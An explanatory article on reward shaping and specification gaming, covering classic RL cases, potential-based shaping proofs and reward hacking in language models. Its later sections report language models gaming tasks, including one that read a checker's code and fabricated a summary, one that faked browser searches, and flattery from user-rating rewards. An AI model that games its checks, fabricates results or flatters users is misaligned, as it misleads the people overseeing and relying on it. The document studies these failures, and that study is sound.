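# Specification gaming in reward shaping, including rewards for an agent's self-generated questions and answers

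## What are reward shaping and specification gaming?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards on the way to a goal, because an agent rewarded only at the goal may hardly ever get there. Specification gaming, often called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the reward as written without doing what the designer intended. Reward shaping creates opportunities for specification gaming because an agent can collect the extra rewards instead of finishing the task.

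### A robot, a ball and a box

In *EAGER*, Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues (2022) reward a simulated robot for answering questions about its own task. One example task is "Put the red ball next to the blue box". They tested the method in a simple grid world that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built in *BabyAI* to study how agents learn to follow instructions.

The state is the full situation at one moment, which includes where the robot, the ball and the box are and what the robot is carrying. In BabyAI the robot observes only a seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it, so it has to look around and remember. An action is one small move, such as turning, stepping forward, or picking up or dropping an object. The policy is the rule for choosing actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the instruction and the observations so far and gives a probability for each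 possible action. After each action the state changes and the environment gives a reward, which is usually zero. This repeats until the robot succeeds or hits a step limit, and one such run is an episode.

The task reward is the reward for doing what the designer wants. BabyAI gives no reward until the robot has completed the whole instruction, and then it gives 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps taken and n_max is the limit. With a limit of 100 steps, a robot that finishes in 12 steps gets 0.89 and one that takes 60 gets 0.46. A robot that carries the ball most of the way and then runs out of time gets zero, the same as one that made no progress.

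Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, and the sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so the 12-step success has a return of 0.89 × 0.99¹¹, or about 0.80. Training searches for an optimal policy, which is one with the highest possible expected return. The designer can convey goals to the agent only through the return.

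### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

A reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy by raising the probability of actions that led to more reward than usual and lowering the probability of those that led to less. When every episode earns zero reward, there is no difference to learn from. An untrained policy acts roughly at random, so with five actions to choose from at each step, it would produce any particular 12-step sequence about once in 244 million attempts. Many different sequences solve the task, so the policy would succeed by chance far more often than that, but still rarely.

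The BabyAI measurements give an idea of how much practice an agent can need to learn a short task. A hand-written bot solves the single-room version of the put-next-to task in about 12 steps on average. The reinforcement learning agent of Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues needed 2.2 to 2.7 million episodes before it succeeded 99% of the time. The same agent learned to walk up to a red ball, with only grey boxes as distractions, in about 17,000 episodes. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) later reduced the put-next-to figure to roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million episodes with a better network.

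Researchers call such a reward sparse. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define the density of a reward as the share of possible transitions between states that give more than the base amount, and call the reward sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. They argue that density is a poor guide to difficulty. On a small map with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, they removed up to four of the transitions that gave no reward. This raised the density, but a randomly exploring agent reached the exit less often.

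Whether an agent is rewarded for the steps it cannot skip, and how soon, seems to matter more. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested this in a cooperative game where agents must cross laser beams while a teammate blocks them. The original game gives no reward for crossing a beam. When they added a reward for each agent's first crossing, the agents learned a good policy much faster. Longer delays in giving that reward, up to four steps, made the policy worse. Picking up the red ball is a similar step, because the robot cannot succeed without it and the task gives no reward for it.

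### What an added reward does

The obvious remedy is to reward the pickup too. The designer adds a shaping reward F to the task reward r, so the agent trains on r + F instead of r alone. For example, F might be 0.1 whenever the robot picks up the red ball. The robot will pick up the ball by chance much more often than it completes the task, so the algorithm has differences in reward to learn from early on. Once the robot picks up the ball routinely, it will also drop it in the right place by luck more often.

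An intrinsic reward is an extra reward computed from the agent's own state, such as its surprise or its confidence. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) treats intrinsic rewards as a type of reward shaping that differs from traditional shaping mainly in being more general, since most intrinsic rewards need no knowledge of the particular task. A typical intrinsic reward encourages novelty. It shrinks each time the agent revisits a state, or it is proportional to the error of a network that predicts what the agent will observe.

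EAGER falls between hand-written rewards and a general bonus for novelty. It hides a word of the instruction, such as "red", and a question-answering network tries to recover the word from what the robot has done so far. If the answer is right, the robot receives a bonus proportional to the network's confidence. The bonus depends on the task, but no engineer has to specify that picking up a ball matters.

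The rule that gives the robot 0.1 for picking up the ball doesn't stop it from dropping the ball and picking it up again. Suppose the robot reaches the ball on the fifth step and alternates between the two actions until the 100-step limit. It makes 48 pickups, and its discounted return is about 3.0. A robot that picks the ball up once and finishes on the twelfth step has a return of about 0.89. The designer meant the 0.1 as a hint, but a good learning algorithm will learn to repeat the pickups because their return is more than three times that of finishing the job.

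### Gaming, failure and welcome surprises

The robot with the endlessly bouncing ball is a case of specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation. They also note that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a score, including by a finished model.

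The second condition separates gaming from an ordinary failure to learn. A robot that never finds the ball also fails to do what the designer wanted, but its low return shows that training has not worked, and more training may well fix it. The robot that keeps picking up the ball has a high and rising return, which looks like success on a chart, and more training under the same reward will only make it better at picking up the ball. To detect the problem, someone has to watch the behaviour or measure something other than the reward.

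It is hard to tell specification gaming from a good idea. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They compare this with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move startled human experts and proved pivotal to the game. Both solutions were unexpected and served the objective as written. Krakovna and colleagues place the block flip at the undesirable end of a spectrum of novelty and Move 37 at the desirable end, but concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

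That concession seems right. The robot could bring the ball and the blue box together by leaving the ball where it is and carrying the box over to it. This is a clever shortcut if the designer wanted the two objects side by side, but it is gaming if the box was marking a spot on the floor. The behaviour and the reward are the same in both cases, so whether it counts as gaming depends on the designer's purpose.

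The fault therefore lies in the specification, not in the learning algorithm, which did what it was designed to do. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a slightly wrong specification may be harmless with a weak algorithm that never finds the loophole, but harmful with a strong one. They list badly designed reward shaping as one cause of specification gaming, giving the example of a boat in a racing game that went in circles hitting bonus targets.

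### The same loop in language models

Language models learn from rewards in much the same way. The state is the question plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. A widely used algorithm for training models to reason is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a scorer gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers out of sixteen are correct and only correct answers earn a reward, of 1 each, a correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely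 and those in answers with negative advantages less likely, and it limits how much a single update can gain from shifting these probabilities. The original version also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy, though according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) many implementations omit that penalty. GRPO was still in use in mid-2026, for example in *SVoT* (2026), a method for spatial reasoning.

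The sparse-reward problem reappears when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) links this limitation to tasks that are too easy or too hard. On hard problems most answers score zero, which *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) gives as a reason for adding exploration rewards.

Developers add rewards for other reasons too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model that received equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. That model tended to mix English and Chinese, so DeepSeek gave its successor an added reward for the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but performance dropped slightly.

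Dividing by the standard deviation can make small bonuses like these count as much as a correct answer. Suppose all sixteen answers to a question are wrong and one of them gets a bonus of 0.1. Its advantage is nearly 4, the same as that of a single correct answer worth 1 among fifteen wrong ones. On questions the model cannot yet solve, the bonus alone determines which answers become more likely, and keeping it small gives no protection against this.

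Recent measurements suggest that this kind of training encourages gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has a list of tasks to complete, but one task file is empty and the checking program checks only the format of each answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% in all four. Some of that rise may reflect ability more than inclination, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat at it. Still, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*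 (2026) provides similar evidence. Its agents earned high visible reward while doing poorly on safety objectives hidden from them, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this.

### Where an agent can exploit an added reward

An added reward can have up to three parts, each of which can go wrong independently. EAGER has all three: the bonus formula, the scorer that computes the bonus, and the question generator that determines what the scorer evaluates.

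The formula sets which events are rewarded, by how much and how often. In the bouncing ball example, the agent exploits this formula. The program detected each pickup correctly, and the mistake was rewarding the pickup 48 times. Carta and colleagues guard against this by removing each question from the list once the network has answered it, and by subtracting the bonuses at the end of a successful episode.

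The scorer turns behaviour into a number. A line of code can score a pickup, but EAGER needs a neural network trained on examples of successful episodes. Such a network can be confidently wrong, especially about behaviour unlike its examples, and an agent that seeks reward is in effect seeking those errors too. This is part of why DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they were susceptible to reward hacking at large scale, so the company used fixed rules and test programs instead. At the opposite extreme from fixed rules, the model being trained scores itself, and its certainty is the reward.

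The question generator can undermine a bonus even when the formula and the scorer are sound. In EAGER, the generator is a fixed rule for masking words, which the robot cannot influence. But if the rule masks only nouns and adjectives, the ball instruction yields questions about "red", "ball", "blue" and "box" and none about "next to". A robot that visited both objects without bringing them together might, in principle, collect every bonus. When a language model writes both the questions and the answers, training can push the generator towards whatever questions are easiest to score well on.

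## How have agents exploited hand-written bonuses and curiosity rewards?

The oldest well-known cases come from robots and games, where an engineer wrote the bonus by hand and the mistake was usually in the formula. In most of them, the agent collects the same bonus repeatedly in a loop, meets the measured condition in an unintended way, or stays near something that supplies bonuses endlessly. The last of these is the main problem with curiosity rewards.

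### Collecting a bonus in a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. Circling also helped it balance, because a bicycle is very stable on a circle of the right size.

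A 2016 presentation of Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) illustrates the problem with a bicycle that receives −1 for each move, 100 for reaching the goal, and a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, the bicycle can exceed any return from finishing by going back and forth for long enough. Subtracting 3 for every move in the wrong direction fixes this, because the same detour then earns 2 − 4 = −2, as it would without the bonus. This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, the general remedy for loops that Ng and colleagues proposed.

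Ng and colleagues also recount a story from David Andre and Astro Teller about a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible. The flaw is the same as in the pickup bonus for the red ball. The designer wanted the robot to have the ball but rewarded it for making contact. A potential-based version would reward the robot for gaining possession and take that reward back when it lost the ball, so repeated contact would earn nothing extra.

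OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known reward loop, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most human players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

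OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward, rather than adding a bonus as the bicycle's designers had, and assumed that a high score meant a good race. It had also put the game into an internal benchmark for racing, so the same score was used to both train and evaluate the agent. On that benchmark, the boat in the lagoon would have looked like a better racer than a human.

OpenAI did not report a fix. It suggested training the agent to imitate human players, since almost all of them would try to finish the course, or having people judge some of the episodes. It thought very little of this feedback might have been enough. It also suggested having the agent infer from many similar games that finishing usually matters, but warned that an agent could draw the wrong lesson from those too.

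### Satisfying the measurement by another route

Designers take such risks because an agent may learn nothing when rewarded only for finishing the task, as happened with the Lego arm that flipped its block. To teach the simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another, Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, added rewards for the stages in between. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 at each step while its fingers are close to the first brick, 0.25 while that brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 while the bricks are stacked. Two more terms increase smoothly as the hand approaches the first brick and as the held brick approaches its place.

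According to the paper's table of rewards, the brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it. The whole method depends on inferences like this one, which uses the brick's height to judge whether the arm has grasped it. In an earlier attempt, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Turning the brick over raised that point, so the arm earned the reward without grasping anything. In another attempt, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible.

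Popov and colleagues give no specific fix for the flip. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would require the top face of the red block to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. They also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In that case, the designer was wrong about the simulator's physics.

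Popov and colleagues also tried starting some episodes partway through the stacking task, at points along the path of a robot arm that could already do it. The arm being trained then sometimes began close enough to success to reach it by chance. They rewarded only the finished stack, and every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This left no bonuses to exploit, but the method needs a human demonstrator or a trained policy to supply the starting points.

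### Staying with an endless source of bonus

In a third failure, the Lego arm grasped the brick but would not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. At the published values, an arm that held the brick for a full 150-step episode would collect at most 37.5 from the grasping reward, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks had returns above 100. But an arm that has never completed a stack has no experience of the larger reward, and every small move towards stacking lowers its reward. A bonus can therefore keep an agent from learning the optimal policy even when that policy is the one the designer wanted.

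Curiosity rewards were meant to prevent agents from getting stuck. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for failing to predict what would happen next:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the action and x′ is the next observation. The function φ turns an observation into a shorter list of features, and f is a network trained to predict those features. The reward is the squared prediction error. It is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as f learns, so the agent has a reason to go somewhere new.

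Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with curiosity as the only reward, and one version of the method scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated and harder to predict as the game goes on, so the curious agent kept knocking out bricks. It also avoided losing its last life, because that restores the familiar wall. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at making new sights come with progress. In a few games they didn't, and the curious agent did worse than the random one.

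The best-known counterexample is a television showing noise. The model f cannot learn to predict random images, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching them. Burda and colleagues tested a version of this in a three-dimensional maze, where the agent could change what was on the screen. With the television present, agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, though some eventually did.

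One common defence is to choose φ so that it keeps only what the agent can influence. That may filter out a television playing by itself, but not one with a remote control, because the agent's own actions change the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness as the motivation for random network distillation, in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for the current observation. The observation fully determines this output, and the prediction error works roughly as a count of how often the agent has seen something similar.

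Rewarding an agent for predicting the next observation correctly, rather than for prediction errors, creates the opposite problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) discusses this kind of reward, which makes sense where surprises are usually dangerous, such as near a cliff. In a safe building, however, an agent can earn it indefinitely by staring at a blank wall.

Lidayan and colleagues explain both cases with the idea that information is valuable to an agent only insofar as it increases the return the agent can expect from acting on it. Learning that one part of a maze is empty is valuable because it leaves a smaller area to search, even though the agent finds no reward there. Prediction error correlates with this value in many environments, but the correlation fails with the television because the noise on its screen is new information that doesn't increase the agent's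 expected return.

### Why learning progress is a safer thing to reward

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed curiosity rewards based on prediction error. In a separate paper that year, he suggested rewarding improvement in prediction instead. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares the two.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect reward indefinitely by watching something random. Suppose it can watch a lamp that is always on, which counts as 1, or a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random. It starts by predicting 0.5 for both, and after each look it moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards what it saw. For the lamp, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, then to 0.405, and so on towards zero. For the screen, the error stays at about 0.5 on average, however long the agent watches.

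A reward for progress equals the fall in error, e_before − e_after. For the lamp, these rewards are 0.05, 0.045 and so on, and their total never exceeds the initial error of 0.5, however long the agent watches. For the screen, the error never falls lastingly, so the rewards should average zero.

That last step depends on how the designer measures progress. The one-step version that Bhaskara and Wang describe calculates both errors on the same observation, just before and just after the network trains on it. If the screen shows 1, the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.55 and the error on that observation falls by 0.05. The next look is just as likely to pull the prediction back down, and the program counts that as an improvement too. With a constant learning rate, the agent would keep receiving a reward of about 0.05 per look forever. This is a tenth of the reward for prediction error, but the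 total has no limit. As with the bicycle, the agent is rewarded for each improvement and not penalized for losing it. Testing the new prediction on a fresh observation removes the bias.

Bhaskara and Wang object to the one-step version on other grounds. A single observation gives a noisy estimate of how much error will remain after training, and the estimate becomes accurate only once the predictor has nearly finished learning. They also point out that neither of the 1991 rewards accounts for what happens to the agent's earlier knowledge. An agent could in principle learn something, forget it while learning something else, and be rewarded for learning it again.

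The alternative reward is based on the total improvement in prediction across everything the agent has visited, so forgetting lowers it. Calculating that total at every step would take too much computation, so it is approximated by the current error minus the error that would remain after unlimited training, which a second network estimates. For the random screen, both errors are close to 0.5, so the reward is close to zero. In a small grid world with both predictable and random parts, this reward trained a more accurate predictor in less time than rewards based on prediction error, rarely visited states or random network distillation.

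The grid world was deliberately simple. Even with a perfect measure of progress, one of Lidayan and colleagues' objections would still apply, because an agent might make real progress at predicting a long film unrelated to its task. The reward for watching would eventually fade, unlike with the noisy television, but the agent could waste a lot of training first.

### Small bonuses in language models

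A format reward can hold back a model that has not yet learned the format. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*SimpleRL-Zoo*, 2025) found that strictly requiring the final answer to be in a box discouraged exploration in models that were poor at following instructions. They dropped the requirement and rewarded only correctness.

Length rewards have a similar problem. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes adding one because answers grew much longer during training. Among the model's answers to a question, the shortest correct answer can earn up to 0.5 extra and the longest answer loses 0.5. Wrong answers can lose reward for length but never gain any. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the length reward has full weight, every correct answer still earns more than every wrong one. But when all the answers are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so training favours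 shorter answers on questions that may need the most thought. Moonshot AI found that the length reward could slow early training, so it added the reward only later.

In late 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI traced the habit to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the browser. This resembles the flipped brick case, since the reward program could detect that the model had used the tool but not whether a search had served any purpose.

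A reward for style can change a model's behaviour outside the setting where the developer applies it. In 2026, OpenAI explained that its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins so often because it had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that turned out to favour metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced a few per cent of ChatGPT's replies but about two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to replies where users had not selected the personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data.

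Flattering answers may be harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### What collections of cases can show

Most of the older examples are famous because people collected them. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 by merging existing lists and taking contributions from other researchers. Their collection shows what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody counted the training runs in which an agent had a similar opportunity and did not take it. It also favours behaviour that someone noticed, understood and found interesting enough to report, so it is more likely to include a boat on fire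 than a slightly inflated score that may pass for success.

Details can also change as the stories spread. In some retellings, the bicycle circles its goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points as a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI's own account, they were the game's ordinary score. The difference matters to anyone using the case as evidence about shaping, because removing an added bonus would not have fixed the boat's behavior.

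Checking every reward in a defined set of publications avoids some of this selection. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. This suggests that badly designed rewards are common, at least in that field. It doesn't show how often agents game their rewards, because an agent may never find the flaw. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how often language models game a task, but in settings built to contain a loophole.

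## When does an added reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The bicycle agent, which earned 3 for each move in the right direction, stopped gaining from going back and forth once each wrong move lost it 3. Ng and colleagues generalised this fix in a theorem, which shows that the set of optimal policies stays the same if the added reward is the change in some number assigned to each state. Researchers call this property policy invariance. Many researchers have since tried to extend it to bonuses the theorem did not cover, such as those for curiosity.

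### The potential-based shaping theorem

A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state. It might be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the agent gets closer. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it, and Φ can be any function of the state, including a bad guess. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had published a version of the result in 1975.

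The proof is a matter of adding up. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later state. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded and the agent carries on forever, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, which leaves

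shaped return = task return − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The same is true from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action remains the best. The gap between any policy's return and the optimal return is also unchanged.

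### A loop with and without a potential

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor five steps from a goal worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. Walking straight to the goal then earns 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ in bonuses and 10γ⁴ for the goal, a total of about 14.5. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which is 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50.3.

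If the bonus is replaced with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, the robot starts at a potential of −5, so every return should rise by 5.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.61 | 14.51 | 14.61 |
| Step forward and back once, then walk | 9.41 | 15.22 | 14.41 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.25 | 5.00 |
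| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

Even a single detour increases the robot's return with the bonus, but with the potential it reduces the return by 0.19, the same as without shaping.

The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 and the step back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95, so each round trip earns a small positive reward. Standing still at the start earns 0.05 per step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that cycles earn no shaping reward, which is true only without discounting. But if the robot loops forever, its discounted shaping rewards add up to the same 5 that the direct walk earns in five steps.

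Parr (2024) mentions in the lecture slides *Shaping* that people sometimes leave out the discount and add a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the corridor, this adds about 0.5 to the return of the endless loop and 4.9 to that of the direct walk. The direct walk still has a comfortably higher return, but the two returns no longer shift by the same amount, and the theorem no longer applies.

A good potential is an estimate of the best return the agent can get from each state. If the estimate were perfect, the optimal shaped return would be zero everywhere and the agent would have almost nothing left to learn. Ng and colleagues tested an approximation in a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They roughly estimated the number of moves needed as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

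Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) shows that an agent learning a table of Q-values makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potential as its initial estimates. A wrong potential therefore does no lasting harm, because experience can correct those estimates. This makes it reasonable to take the potential from an unreliable source. In 2026, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposed taking it from a language model, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* used a model that also processes images. Such a model's misjudgements can waste training time, but they cannot change which policy is optimal.

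### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a shaping reward depends only on the transition and does not have the potential form, it changes the optimal policy for some combination of environment and task reward. A designer who knows nothing about the task can therefore guarantee an unchanged optimal policy only by using the potential form or rescaling the whole reward.

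Some other bonuses also leave the best behaviour unchanged in some tasks. If the bonus in the corridor is 0.1 instead of 1, the endless loop earns about 5.0 and the direct walk about 10.1, so the walk is still optimal. But if the goal is worth only 1, the walk earns about 1.5 and the loop is again the better choice. The designer therefore needs to know what the goal is worth to choose a bonus that is small enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve a particular task's optimal policies, which includes more than potential-based shaping.

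### Why most other rewards are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked when it is safe to train on one reward while caring about another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

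J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from one policy to the other improves one return and worsens the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, so this reward and the owner's true reward form a hackable pair. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks a plan above another that cleans more rooms, so it forms an unhackable pair with the true reward.

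The reward is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing has an expected reward of 0.5, while a policy that always cleans the kitchen gets no reward, even though the owner would prefer the clean kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost always so. If the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that an expected return is a weighted sum,

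J(π) = Σ R(s, a) v(s, a)

where v(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. Each reward function therefore has a single direction in which returns rise fastest, like a flat, sloping field. If two such slopes point in different directions, some small step goes up one and down the other. Restricting attention to policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help, because that set still includes small variations in every direction. Neither does restricting it to policies that are nearly deterministic.

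Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable pair of reward functions that rank the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they did, every reward function would rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or as all equal, so no two rankings could be different but compatible.

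Potential-based shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return, so it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, which is the exception the impossibility theorem allows. The corridor bonus of 0.1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but alters the ranking of other policies, so it does not qualify. With that bonus, a robot that stands still for 150 steps and then walks to the goal has a return of about 2.2, while the endless loop, which never reaches the goal, has a return of 5.0. An agent that has not yet found the direct walk could therefore improve its score by abandoning the goal.

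Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. One wrongly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if no learning algorithm would ever encounter that pair. Proving a reward unhackable therefore rules out hacking, but a reward classed as hackable may never be hacked in practice.

### The potential at the end of an episode

In the proof, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanished because the agent carried on forever. Real episodes end, and an agent can influence the final state. In the ball-and-box task, suppose Φ is 3 while the robot holds the ball and 0 otherwise. Picking up the ball earns 2.97, dropping it earns −3, and repeating the two earns nothing after discounting. But a robot that picks up the ball and holds it until the 100-step limit never receives that −3. Its return is 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.10, compared with 0.80 for finishing the task in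 12 steps.

The standard remedy, which Grześ proposed in 2017, is to count the potential as zero at the end of every episode, whatever state the agent is in. The robot then loses 3 if it reaches the time limit while holding the ball, and its return falls to zero.

The remedy can mislead an agent early in training. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations, and breaking one ends the episode. Because the potentials before that point are negative and the final potential is zero, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for the breakage. The return over the whole episode is still correct.

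Setting the potential to zero in final states also means the agent learns less from failure. When only the goal gives a task reward, every failed episode from the same start has the same shaped return, however close the agent came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials in final states, which gives up the exact guarantee in exchange for a more lasting push towards the goal.

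Potential-based shaping can have no effect on language models trained with GRPO, which usually compares total rewards for several answers to one question. All the answers start from the same state, so if the final potential is zero and there is no discounting, shaping adds the same amount to every answer's total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. To get any effect, a developer has to reward individual parts of an answer or break the conditions of the theorem. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the change in a provisional answer's score between two points. This reward has the potential-based form, but the method applies it to whole answers and rescales it within each group, so *TACO* treats the theorem as an argument for the form of the reward and not as a guarantee for the full training method.

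### Bonuses that depend on history

Ng and colleagues' potential depends only on the current state, but a curiosity reward depends on what the agent has seen before. Devlin and Kudenko took a first step toward covering such rewards in 2012 by proving that the potential can change over time without changing the best behaviour. The potential terms still cancel as long as the amount added when the agent enters a state equals the amount subtracted when it leaves.

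Giving each bonus only once is simpler and prevents loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which route is best. Suppose the robot can finish the ball-and-box task in 10 steps by carrying the box to the ball, or in 12 by carrying the ball to the box. The faster route has a return of about 0.83 and the slower one 0.80. A single bonus of 0.1 for picking up the ball on the fifth step raises the slower route's return to about 0.90, above that of the faster route.

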